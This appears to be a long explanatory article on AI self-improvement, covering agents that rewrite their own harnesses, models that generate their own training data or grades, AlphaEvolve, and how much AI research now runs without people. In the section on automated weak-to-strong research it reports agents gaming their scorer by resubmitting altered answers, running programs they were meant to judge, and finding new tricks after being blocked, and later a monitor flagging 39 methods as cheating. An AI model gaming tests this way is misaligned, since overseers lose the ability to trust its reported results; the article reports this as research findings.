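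The runs with version 47 as editor ended at an average grade of 0.780, and those with the human-engineered editor at 0.782. The runs with version 47 got near their final level in about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the others, which might mean that version 47 is the better editor. But Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive because each editor had only three runs and the differences between runs were large.

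The final grades may be a poor measure here. The main run also ended close to 0.78, so there may not be much room above that level on Weco's tasks. If so, a good editor and a mediocre one would reach the same grade at different speeds. Chen and colleagues also point out that once each editor has made a change, the two are working on different agents, so the test compares whole runs rather than the two editors at the same point. A cleaner test would repeatedly give both editors the same agent and compare their next rewrites, but it would be expensive because each rewrite has to go through the whole set of research tasks. Weco already considered more runs of its own test too costly.

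In the test, a machine-made agent could replace an editor that people had spent two years developing, with no obvious loss. Weco could therefore close the loop, but doing so brought no measurable benefit.

Hyperagents did show a clear gain in the ability to improve, and the results most likely differ because the systems started at different levels. The first hyperagent was deliberately crude, and a log and some notes were enough to make it a much better improver, whereas Weco's editor was already good. The evidence so far suggests that an agent can fix a bad improvement process, but it doesn't show whether an agent can keep improving a good one.

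### What people fixed in advance

Nobody intervened in Weco's run for eight days, but before it started, people had chosen the models, the research tasks, the scoring method, the budget for each task, and the starting agent. They had also written the rule for keeping the agent with the highest grade. The agents could rewrite how they searched for solutions within a task, but not how the outer loop selected agents.

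The three systems draw the line in different places:

| Part of the system | Darwin Gödel Machine | Hyperagents | AIDE², main run |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the agent does its tasks | Agent can edit | Agent can edit | Editor can change |
| The code that makes the edits | Agent can edit | Agent can edit | Fixed |
| How the system decides what to improve | Fixed | Agent can edit | Fixed |
| Which agent to edit next | Fixed | Fixed, apart from a side experiment | Fixed |
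| Tasks and scoring | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
| The model's weights | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |

A hyperagent can rewrite its own editor, but *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a review of self-improvement research, notes that this doesn't mean it can also rewrite the rules for testing and accepting its work. In Hyperagents, Zhang and colleagues kept those rules fixed for safety, to stop the agents from gaming the tests, and to make runs comparable. Similarly, *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) lets a model revise the written method for improving a robot agent, but an automatic check rejects any method that contains an instruction to weaken a check.

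These systems keep the same underlying model, which probably limits them a great deal. An early example is STOP, a 2024 program that improves other programs and then receives its own code to improve. *Dalek* (2026) recounts that STOP's average performance rose from round to round with GPT-4 and fell with weaker models, so a model has to be good enough at editing before self-editing helps.

A better harness can sometimes make up for a weaker model. With a budget of $20 per run, Gemini 3 Flash scored 1858 on the contest problems in version 85 of Weco's harness, while Claude Fable 5, a much stronger model, scored 1796 in the starting harness. On the machine-learning competitions, however, Fable 5 did about equally well in both harnesses. Some of the changes these loops find may work around a model's weaknesses, and those changes would matter less as models improve.

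*Dalek* cites an experiment in which automatic harness rewriting did not consistently beat giving the agent more computation for each task on the same budget. Weco's fixed budgets don't show which approach is better, because they cover only what each agent uses on a task and exclude the eight days of searching for a better agent. Someone with a single hard problem might do better to spend the search money on that problem, while a lasting improvement to the harness helps with many later tasks.

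### Newer ways to choose the edits

Later systems have mostly kept the basic loop and changed the evidence behind each edit. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents worked from one failed task at a time. The *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) can also compare an agent's attempts at different tasks, or two agents' attempts at the same task. Suppose an agent fails one task that relies on five parts of its harness, then another that shares only two of those parts. If a single fault caused both failures, it must be in one of those two parts, so a random guess is right half the time instead of a fifth of the time. Comparing a failed attempt with another agent's successful attempt at the same task can help rule out parts in a similar way.

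With a small open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, this system improved its Polyglot score from 50.8% to 93.3% without changing the model's weights. The resulting harness scored 96.9% with a larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes a more radical system, ELITE, which doesn't test new agents on tasks at all. Its coauthors include Schmidhuber, who proposed 23 years earlier that a machine should prove its rewrites useful. In each round, ELITE inspects the current agent's code and proposes seven improvements. It builds each one separately from the same parent, compares the results, and writes a new agent that combines the changes that seem to work well together. In one round, it combined a change that let the agent read a command's complete output with another that told it whether the command had failed. An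 automatic check confirms only that the new agent runs and has the parts it needs.

The researchers compared ELITE with the two earlier systems, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the model throughout. They averaged the scores over three runs, and took the time and cost of the older systems from their original runs:

| System | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
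| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% | – | – |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% | 43 hours | $45 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 16 hours | $30 |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% | 5 hours | $8 |

The older systems chose their agents by how they scored on the same 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks reported in the first column. They improved a lot on those tasks and hardly at all on the other two benchmarks, which looks a lot like overfitting. ELITE never used those results, so it could not have overfit to them. With a different model, Qwen-3.7-Plus, ELITE fell further behind on SWE-bench Pro (45.6% against 50.0% for the Darwin Gödel Machine) but again did better on the other two benchmarks.

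ELITE still needs some form of grading. The language model judges which changes belong together, and the automatic check rejects agents that don't work. Without that check, the final agents scored below the starting agent on all three benchmarks. The check doesn't catch agents that run but perform badly. In one round examined afterwards, six of the seven trial versions solved between 77% and 83% of the tasks and the other solved 3%. The agent ELITE kept also got worse twice during that run before finishing at 86.7%. This did little harm over ten rounds, but in a much longer run, no measured score would show that the agent was getting worse.

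*SelfSearch* (2026) also uses no task scores. Its agent edits a copy of itself using records of earlier attempts at self-editing, including the changes it made and the results of automatic checks. The same agent edits and does the tasks, so it can learn about both from the records. The Red Queen Gödel Machine, by contrast, keeps the evaluation and improves the evaluators along with the agents, according to a survey by Chen and colleagues. That could keep the tests useful as the agents get stronger, but a rising score could then come from a better agent or an easier test.

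All these systems improve themselves in a run that somebody starts for that purpose. Live-SWE-agent, one of the systems in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), instead changes its own harness, mainly its tools, while working on a software problem. A request to fix a bug therefore also triggers self-editing.

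## Models that help to train themselves

An agent that rewrites its harness changes how it uses its model but not the model itself. Changing the model normally takes more training. Models can now do much of the preparation for that training, including writing problems and study material and assigning grades.

### How changing weights differs from changing a harness

A person can read an agent's edit to its harness, and can undo it by restoring the old file. A training run is slower, and its result is harder to check. It may occupy specialised chips for hours or, for a large new model, months. It produces billions of numbers that nobody can read, so people have to test the model to find out what changed. The new weights also have no effect on users until someone installs them:

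```
candidate = train(weights, data, grader)
if approve(candidate):
    deploy(candidate)
```

An agent with write access to its own tools usually has permission to do neither.

Training has advantages, though. A lesson in the weights is there in every conversation, while a lesson stored in a note takes up space in the prompt and works only if the harness supplies it. Developers can also go back to the old weights if an update goes badly. In their survey of self-improvement research, Chen and colleagues contrast this with libraries of skills shared by many agents, where a faulty skill can spread from one agent to another.

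### R-Zero: a model that sets itself problems

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, tried to improve a model without giving it any problems or answers. They started with two copies of a small open model. One copy, the Challenger, learns to write maths problems, and the other, the Solver, learns to answer them. Each round has four steps:

1. The Challenger writes problems and the Solver answers each one ten times. Training rewards the Challenger for problems that divide the Solver's answers.
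2. The Challenger then writes 8,000 new problems.
3. The Solver answers each of these ten times, and a program labels the most common answer as correct. It keeps the problem if between three and seven of the ten answers match that label.
4. Training rewards the Solver for giving the labelled answer.

The main part of the Challenger's reward is:

```
reward = 1 - 2 * |agreement - 0.5|
```

Here `agreement` is the share of answers that match the most common one. The reward is 1 if five of the ten match and 0.2 if nine match. A penalty for near-copies stops the Challenger from repeating one good problem.

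A vote can produce better answers than a single attempt. If the Solver gets a problem right six times out of ten, the right answer wins, and training makes the Solver give it more consistently. But if the Solver gives the right answer only three times and the same wrong answer four times, the wrong answer wins. The program still keeps the problem and trains the Solver to repeat the mistake. The Challenger's reward makes such cases more likely, because it is higher for problems on which no answer is far ahead.

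Huang and colleagues measured how often the labels were right by taking 200 problems from each of the first three rounds and comparing the labels with answers from GPT-4o, which they assumed to be correct. The maths scores come from separate, standard tests. These are the results for a model with 4 billion weights:

| Round | Average maths score | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.6 | – |
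| 1 | 48.1 | 79% |
| 2 | 48.4 | 69% |
| 3 | 49.1 | 63% |
| 4 | 46.5 | Not measured |

Most of the gain came in the first round, and the fourth round reversed much of it. A model with 0.6 billion weights performed best after one round. The problems got harder, as intended. The Solver from round one answered 59% of that round's problems correctly but only 47% of round three's. Harder problems made the vote less reliable, and by round three more than a third of the labels were wrong.

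The labels' falling accuracy is a plausible cause of the decline, but the experiment doesn't isolate it, and the maths score was still rising while the labels got worse. Chengsong Huang, the lead author, told VentureBeat that the problem was fundamental to this kind of training and described R-Zero as a proof of concept.

After further training on problems that people had labelled, the model still scored 2.35 points higher than one trained only on those problems. The Solver gained only a little over a third as much from an untrained Challenger's problems as from a trained one's.

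### SEAL: a model that writes its own study notes

R-Zero's model practises without new information from outside. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a method that instead gives a model a text and has it write its own training material for learning the text's contents. The paper calls this material a self-edit. In some experiments, the self-edit also includes instructions for the training run, such as how large each change to the weights should be.

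Suppose a passage reports that a bridge replaced a ferry in 1932. The model might write "People crossed by ferry before 1932" and "The ferry no longer ran once the bridge opened". A program trains the model on these notes and then asks it questions about the passage without showing it the passage. If the notes help, the program trains the model to write more notes like them. There are two loops, one inside the other:

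```
repeat:
    for each passage:
        for each of 5 attempts:
            notes = write_notes(model, passage)
            trial = train(model, notes)
            result = test(trial, questions)
    model = train_to_write(model, best_notes)
```

The inner training run teaches the model about a passage. The outer one teaches it how to write notes. Zweiger and colleagues ran two rounds of the outer loop with 50 passages, using a model with 7 billion weights. They then tested it on new passages, both one at a time and with 200 passages in a single training run:

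| What the model trained on | Correct answers, one passage | Correct answers, 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage only | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| The passage and its own notes, before SEAL | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| The passage and notes by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| The passage and its own notes, after SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

The model's notes became more useful for its own training, and slightly more useful than notes by the much larger GPT-4.1. The model had become better at improving itself, but further rounds brought diminishing returns. Zweiger and colleagues suspect that it had quickly settled on a good style of note.

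In another experiment, a model with 1 billion weights had to solve visual puzzles after seeing a few examples. In its self-edits, the model chose from tools that people had written, such as ones that rotate or flip the examples to make more training data. Before SEAL's training, 8 of 40 self-edits tried on eight new puzzles led to a correct answer. Afterwards, 29 of 40 did. A training recipe designed by people solved every puzzle, but the researchers had picked puzzles that a good recipe could solve.

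SEAL is slow because grading each self-edit requires training and testing a model, which takes 30 to 45 seconds. The 250 self-edits in one round would take two to three hours if run one after another. SEAL also doesn't prevent forgetting, so the model's scores on earlier passages gradually fell as the researchers trained it on new ones.

SEAL also needs questions with known answers for every passage. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write its own questions and answers while the passage is still in its context. Mistakes in those answers could then distort the training, as they do in R-Zero.

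*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a follow-up, points out that a self-edit could in principle be any program, including one that changes the harness. But in both studies, the model supplies only training data and settings, which a fixed procedure applies.

### Models that grade their own answers

Many requests, such as those for advice or a short story, have no known answer to check against. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had a model write several answers to each request and then score them itself, following written instructions. Training made the highest-scoring answer more likely and the lowest-scoring one less likely, and the trained model then repeated the process.

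After three rounds of training on answers it had graded itself, Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, beat versions of GPT-4 and Claude 2 from that time on a test of following instructions. It also got better at grading, so each round could start with a better grader than the last. These models are long out of date, but the experiment was an early example of a loop in which a model and its grader improve together.

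The weakness is that the model has the same blind spots when it scores answers as when it writes them. If it slightly prefers answers that sound confident, it will train itself to sound confident, and its next set of scores won't reveal the mistake.

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) ran the method for four rounds on a smaller model, which scored 26.9%, 30.4%, 34.9% and 35.5%, so the gain had almost stopped by the last round. When the model also judged its own judgements and trained on the results, it reached 39.4%. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024), a similar self-judging model scored 20.3% and 21.8% in its first two rounds and then fell to 16.9%. The researchers reused the same requests in every round and thought new ones might reduce the drop.

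*Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reports that earlier self-grading methods also performed poorly at mathematics. It has the model judge each step of a solution instead of the whole answer.

### Why a program that checks answers helps

In their survey, Chen and colleagues rank graders from formal proof checkers, the strongest, down to a model's opinion of its own work. They find that demonstrated self-improvement is generally stronger where the grader is stronger. Self-training works where a program can check the answers, as in code and maths, and less well elsewhere.

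A program that checks solutions can identify a correct answer even if the model rarely produces one. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, it has a better than 99% chance of solving it at least once in 5,000 attempts. The program can pick out the successful attempt, and training can then make such attempts more common. Voting can make a model more consistent, but it would discard such a rare answer as an outlier.

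Being able to check answers doesn't guarantee better results, however. Absolute Zero, another self-training method, trains its model on programming problems and runs the code to check the answers. Huang and colleagues found that it raised their 4-billion-weight model's maths score to 46.4, about three points below the score with R-Zero, probably because R-Zero trained the model on maths.

Training can collapse even when the grader is correct. The survey describes experiments in which models trained on code with an accurate pass-or-fail test, and their success rate rose and then fell within the same run, sometimes almost to zero. Two standard methods of limiting how much the weights change didn't prevent this. R-Zero's wrong labels may therefore be only part of the reason for its decline.

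### What newer methods do about the decline

Some of R-Zero's successors bring in information from outside. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) shows the Challenger a few problems written by people, and trains the Solver on medium-difficulty problems from both people and the Challenger. In *Dr. Zero* (2026), one model writes questions for a search agent, and both the question writer and the agent rely on an external search system. As the agent improves, the question writer gets less reward for easy questions, which pushes it towards questions that take more steps to answer.

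Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *J-Zero*, train the judge along with the Challenger and the Solver. Their judge is a separate model that gives any answer a score, so the method also works for open-ended tasks such as writing. To avoid training the judge on its own opinions, they use pairs of answers in which one should be better because of how the models produced it:

- The Solver and the Challenger both answer a task. The Solver's answer should be better, because training has rewarded only the Solver for answering well.
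- The Challenger splits a task into parts, the Solver answers each part, and the Challenger combines the results. This answer should be better than one the Solver wrote in a single attempt.

Chu and colleagues checked these assumptions by having Claude Opus 4.8 compare the answers. The Solver beat the Challenger in 88% of comparisons in the first round, and this fell to about 66% in later rounds as the tasks got harder. The combined answers won 21% of the time in the first round, so most of those labels were probably wrong. From the fourth round they won more than half the time, and eventually 70% to 80%.

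J-Zero was still improving in its tenth and last round. In the same study, R-Zero peaked in the second. The table gives each method's best average scores with a 4-billion-weight model:

| Method | Tasks with checkable answers | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.9 | 9.6 |
| R-Zero | 49.6 | 12.7 |
| J-Zero with a judge that never changes | 52.7 | 16.4 |
| J-Zero | 54.4 | 20.8 |

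Scores levelled off after about three rounds with the unchanging judge, so training the judge seems to prolong the improvement. But the version with the unchanging judge still achieved about four fifths of J-Zero's gain on checkable tasks and three fifths on open-ended ones, so much of the benefit came from having a good judge at the start. Chu and colleagues used a ready-made judge with 8 billion weights, twice as many as the Solver, so the method draws on the judge's earlier training even though it needs no new data.

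Ten rounds are a clear advance on two or three, but they don't show that the improvement would continue indefinitely. They also don't show that the method would work in the largest models, since Chu and colleagues tested none with more than 8 billion weights.

### AlphaEvolve and the training of Gemini

The experiments described so far used small models or, in Yuan and colleagues' case, one that is now old. AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google DeepMind, has affected the training of the company's main models. It searches for better programs instead of writing training data, and some of those programs help to train Gemini, the model that AlphaEvolve runs on.

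Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe how it works. An engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes code that scores the result. AlphaEvolve then repeats a loop:

1. It picks an earlier program from a database, along with others as inspiration.
2. A Gemini model proposes a change.
3. The engineer's code runs the new program and scores it.
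4. The database stores the program and its score for later rounds.

Google's engineers used AlphaEvolve to speed up a kernel, a small program that performs one operation on a chip. This kernel multiplies large tables of numbers during Gemini's training, and AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide the multiplication into smaller pieces. The kernel became 23% faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025).

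The saving was so much smaller than the speed-up because the kernel did only a small part of the work. A 23% increase in speed cuts an operation's running time by about 19%:

```
1 - 1 / 1.23 = 0.187
0.01 / 0.187 = 0.053
```

The kernel must therefore have taken about 5% of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that. A 1% saving shortens a 100-day training run by one day, and ten separate savings of that size would shorten it by a little under ten days.

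Google also reported that AlphaEvolve sped up another common kernel, FlashAttention, by as much as 32.5%. A scheduling rule it found had been recovering an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity for more than a year. AlphaEvolve also cut the time needed to optimise a kernel from weeks of expert work to days of automated experiments. That may matter more than the 1% if engineers use the freed time to find further savings.

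A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the agent as a regular tool for designing the company's AI chips. Google built one of AlphaEvolve's circuit designs into the next generation of those chips. AlphaEvolve also took two days to find better rules for what a computer should keep in its fast memory, a job that had taken people months. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. Google gave no new figure for Gemini's training time, so the 1% remains the only published measure of how much AlphaEvolve has sped up the training of its own models.

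The process is recursive because a better Gemini model improves AlphaEvolve, as Novikov and colleagues found when they compared underlying models, and AlphaEvolve makes the next Gemini cheaper to train. But cheaper training makes the next model more capable only if Google spends the savings on more training or experiments, and a 1% saving pays for little of either.

### Who made the decisions

People started every one of these runs, but they left different amounts of the remaining work to the models:

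| System | Who started the run | Source of the data or programs | Grader | Who decided to deploy the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Zero | Researchers | The model wrote maths problems | The model's most common answer | Nobody; it was an experiment |
| SEAL | Researchers | The model wrote notes on passages the researchers chose | Questions with known answers | Nobody; it was an experiment |
| Self-rewarding models | Researchers | The model answered a set of requests | The same model | Nobody; it was an experiment |
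| J-Zero | Researchers | The model wrote tasks and answers | A judge model that trained during the run | Nobody; it was an experiment |
| AlphaEvolve | Google's engineers | Gemini rewrote a program the engineers supplied | Code the engineers wrote | Google's staff |

Google's chip designers checked AlphaEvolve's circuit before using it, according to VentureBeat. Choosing what to ask AlphaEvolve for can also take a lot of human work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using it for mathematics, found that experts spent many months working out which goals and constraints would lead to valid solutions. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes a programmer supplying the instructions, the first program and the scoring code.

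R-Zero needed the least human help once it was running. Its researchers describe it as fully autonomous, and a program could easily have started the fourth round or any later one. But its rewards measured only how well the model's answers agreed with one another, so the training loop could not detect that the fourth round had made the model worse. The researchers found this out by giving the model maths tests with known answers.

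## How much of AI research runs without people

R-Zero's researchers chose the experiment, wrote the training loop, and noticed when the training stopped helping. Building a large commercial model takes the same kinds of work on a much bigger scale. Suppose a laboratory's models lose track of instructions in long conversations, and it wants the next model to do better. The job divides roughly into seven steps:

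1. Choose the problem. Someone decides that fixing this matters more than, say, making the model cheaper to run.
2. Propose an experiment, such as training a small model on longer conversations.
3. Write the code for it.
4. Run it, which includes finding out why it crashed overnight.
5. Judge the result. The small model now scores three points higher, but that could be luck, or a gain that disappears in a larger model.
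6. Decide to include the change when training the large model, which may take months.
7. Decide to release the new model.

By late 2026, AI systems at the leading companies did most of the work in the middle of this list, and people made the decisions at the beginning and end.

| Step | What AI systems did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the problem | Very little | Set the priorities |
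| Propose an experiment | Designed every experiment in a few projects with a fixed goal | Set the goal, and chose the direction in most other research |
| Write the code | Wrote most of it | Described the task, steered and reviewed |
| Run it | Ran training jobs on small models, watched other runs and fixed crashes | Stepped in on many of the longer tasks |
| Judge the result | Compared scores on fixed tests and looked for bugs | Built the tests and decided which results to trust |
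| Decide to train | No reported case of deciding alone | Decided |
| Decide to release | No reported case of deciding alone | Decided |

### Writing and running the code

Anthropic reports that, as of May 2026, Claude contributed more than 80% of the lines of code going into the company's main codebase. Before the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. The 80% figure is probably a little low, because Anthropic can't trace every line to its author and some of the remaining lines came from other automatic tools. Engineers were also merging about eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

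A count of lines also doesn't show who decided what the code should do. An engineer who describes a feature in two sentences and then checks the result may have made every important decision without writing any of the code. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code* reports that AI generates three quarters of Google's new code, up from a quarter in October 2024, and that human developers then review it.

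A figure from *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google DeepMind's safety report on a new model, comes closer to measuring autonomy. AI wrote most of the production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, as Decrypt reported in October in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. This is compatible with Anthropic's 80%, because AI can write code while a person steers it. If AI writes every line of 100 changes and a person steers 88 of them, AI has written 100% of the code and worked alone on 12% of the changes.

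Anthropic's closest equivalent is the share of coding sessions in which Claude clearly succeeded without needing correction. On the most open-ended tasks, that share reached 76% in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another Claude model judged the sessions, and a person still supplied each task.

In one of these tasks, a routine upgrade had begun crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text about the problem, access to the computers, and little else. Claude tested one setting at a time, traced the crashes to an obscure debugging option, and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic estimates this would normally take two to three days. In April, Claude also made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years, so nobody would have done it.

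OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that several teams held office hours to help researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell during 2026 as coding agents took over the troubleshooting, and one team stopped holding the sessions. But the agents still needed help with longer jobs, and people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

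Anthropic says that human review of code is now a bottleneck. A Google employee quoted in 404 Media's *Google Employees Internally Share Memes About How Its AI Sucks* complained of the same thing, along with slow tests. At Anthropic, a Claude reviewer also reads every proposed change, and the company estimates that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot's website.

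### Experiments with a fixed goal

AI systems have done their most impressive research where someone had already defined success as a number. Anthropic asks each new model to make the same code, which trains a small AI model, run as fast as possible while still passing a set of checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

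The figure of 52 depends heavily on how wasteful the starting code was, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speed-up of real training. Google's engineers had presumably removed most of the easy waste from Gemini's training code before AlphaEvolve cut the total training time by 1%. Comparing models on identical code is more informative, and the improvement in a year was very large.

A project that Anthropic published in April gave agents more freedom. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, set them an open problem in AI safety. People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and researchers study this by having a weak model supervise a stronger one. The weak model labels some training data, with mistakes, and the strong model has to learn the task from those labels. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the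 strong model achieves:

```
gap recovered = (result - weak model) / (best case - weak model)
```

The best case is the strong model's score after training on correct labels. Suppose the weak model gets 60% of the answers right and the best case is 80%. A training method that reaches 64.6% recovers 23% of the gap, and one that reaches 79.4% recovers 97%.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods to predict which chatbot replies people prefer. Their best result was 23%. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 97% after five days, or 800 hours of agent time in total. The agents proposed hypotheses, designed and ran the experiments, and shared their findings on a forum. Their run cost about $18,000.

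People chose the problem, the models, the data and the scoring rule, and supplied working code for the known methods. They also gave each agent a different rough direction to explore. When Wen and colleagues left out these directions, the agents soon converged on a few approaches and the final result was worse. Giving the agents a fixed sequence of steps also made them less successful, because they couldn't run a small test of a doubtful idea before committing to a full experiment.

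The 97% figure probably overstates the agents' success. They could submit answers to the scoring program as often as they liked, so they could keep whatever scored well on that particular test. Some also cheated. An agent could change its answer to one test question, resubmit, and see from the score which answer was right. On a coding task, agents were supposed to judge programs with the weak model's help, but ran them instead. The researchers had not predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after the researchers tried to block them.

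Wen and colleagues then tested two of the agents' ideas on new kinds of data. The best one worked for both maths and coding, while the other worked only for maths. They also tried one of the leading ideas, which had recovered 78% of the gap on a model with 4 billion weights, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It gained half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect that they applied it badly, since they tried only one simple way of extracting the model's preferences.

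### Ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) applied the approach to ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs, and helping with disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the existing research and then proposed training methods for up to 48 hours. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one chip.

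This study made cheating harder. A separate program tested the trained model, and the agents never saw the test questions. There were three to five tests for each failure, and the score was the geometric mean of the improvements. If a method removes 90% of the problem on one test and 10% on another, the ordinary average is 50% but the geometric mean is 30%:

```
(0.9 + 0.1) / 2    = 0.5
sqrt(0.9 * 0.1)    = 0.3
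```

A method that does nothing on one of the tests scores zero overall, so an agent can't get a good score by fixing only the easiest one. On another test, hidden from the agents until the end, the leading method for each of the ten failures beat the untrained model. The methods selected for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* compared AI agents' methods for reducing ten alignment failures with 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on AI safety and published on at least one of the failures. The ideas covered seven of the ten. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, and it took them 6.4 hours on average. For deception, the agents removed 85% of the problem and the human researchers removed 20%.

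The comparison wasn't fair, and Chen, Wen and Kirchner don't present it as fair. The people had up to eight hours to develop an idea and never saw how it performed, so they couldn't revise it. The agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which will have done well by luck. A researcher who could also have tried 150 versions would surely have done better, but would have cost $150 an hour, compared with about $4 for an agent.

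Another 60 runs give more direct evidence about human guidance. Half began with one of the human ideas, and in the other half the agents chose where to start. The two groups did about equally well, so on these problems, at least, direction from an experienced person gave no measurable benefit.

The tests have some weaknesses. Every reported method lowered the model's score for following instructions, sometimes by 12 points, and the check for lost abilities was too coarse to reject a drop of that size. A monitor also flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods as cheating. In most of these cases, the agent had trained the same model again in the hope of a luckier score. None of the flagged methods became the reported result.

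One part of the study comes close to a model helping to build its successor. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that hadn't yet received most of its alignment training. It tried more than 50 datasets in about 60 hours. The best, with around 2,400 examples, brought the early version to 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the released model. That is striking for so little data, but Sonnet 5 was optimising for this audit, while Anthropic's ordinary training had to prepare the model for everything else too. People also chose the ten behaviours and allowed Sonnet 5 to change only the data.

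### Choosing what to try next

Anthropic used records of real research sessions from early 2026 to test how well models decide whether to fix, change or abandon a failed experiment. It found 129 moments at which a researcher had taken an unproductive direction, showed several models the work up to that point, and asked them what to do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, compared each suggestion with what the researcher did. It judged Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion better 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025.

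The obvious problem is that Anthropic chose moments when the human had gone wrong. On another 127 moments, when the researcher had made a good choice, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Let `p` be the share of moments at which researchers go wrong:

```
model's suggestion is better = 0.64 * p + 0.20 * (1 - p)
```

If researchers go wrong half the time, the model's suggestion is better than theirs 42% of the time. It is better more often than not only if researchers go wrong more than about 68% of the time. The model could still be useful as a second opinion, but someone would have to judge which of the two suggestions is better.

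*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests how well models judge whole projects. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for AI safety research, and experienced researchers scored them. For each of 92 pairs of proposals, a model has to pick the one the researchers preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with them on 60% of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher.

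Flipping a coin would get 46 of the 92 pairs right on average, with a standard deviation of about 4.8. Fable 5 got about 55, which is less than two standard deviations better. It was also the best of many models, so luck probably helped. Some models that are excellent at long coding jobs, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, did about as well as chance.

Almost all the models scored within two standard deviations of chance. The test has too few pairs to rank them reliably, but the results show little sign of the rapid improvement seen in nearly every coding test.

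People aren't especially good at this either. The researchers' agreement was an estimated 53% before they discussed the proposals. It rose to 68% after Baig and colleagues had them discuss their disagreements and kept only the judgements they felt strongly about, and to 77% when the test included only pairs with a large gap in scores. The 92 pairs are therefore the ones that people found clearest, which makes the models' results look worse. But the labels are based on which projects researchers preferred, not which would have succeeded, so a model that correctly picked the less popular project would be marked wrong.

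A reader commenting on *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that Fable 5 had used very little computation and couldn't search the web. Both the researchers and Fable 5 might do better with more time. An agent that can't spot unsound methods may efficiently carry out flawed research. SoundnessBench (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a larger test built from 1,099 real proposals, measures whether models can spot such methods before anyone spends money on them.

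Agents could beat 28 experienced researchers at fixing alignment failures, even though models can hardly tell a good proposal from a bad one. The agents probably succeeded because they didn't need to judge methods in advance. They could try about 150 methods at half an hour each, which is 75 hours of computing, and keep the one that did best on the tests. Wen and colleagues make a similar point when they ask whether research needs taste or just a wide enough variety of attempts.

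Making many attempts and keeping the best works only while each attempt takes little time and compute. A laboratory can't train 150 large models for months each, so it has to judge from small experiments what will work in a large model. Wen and colleagues' disappointing test with Claude Sonnet 4 illustrates how unreliable that can be. Anthropic replies that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that few of the decisions involved require rare insight. This is plausible for much of the work, but somebody still has to decide what to scale up.

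### Judging the results

Automatic tests also don't show whether a result means what it seems to mean. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three attempts at automated research at Arcadia Impact, a research organisation. Each run produced a couple of hundred proposed code changes, full of jargon, and researchers who read them often got the wrong impression. The agents sometimes misunderstood the purpose of a task and raised a score that had little to do with that purpose.

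Partly to deal with this, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had their agents write a short paper on every method before seeing its result. The agents couldn't change the paper afterwards, so they couldn't invent an explanation for a lucky success. This makes the work easier to check, but there are 1,601 of these papers, more than most people will read.

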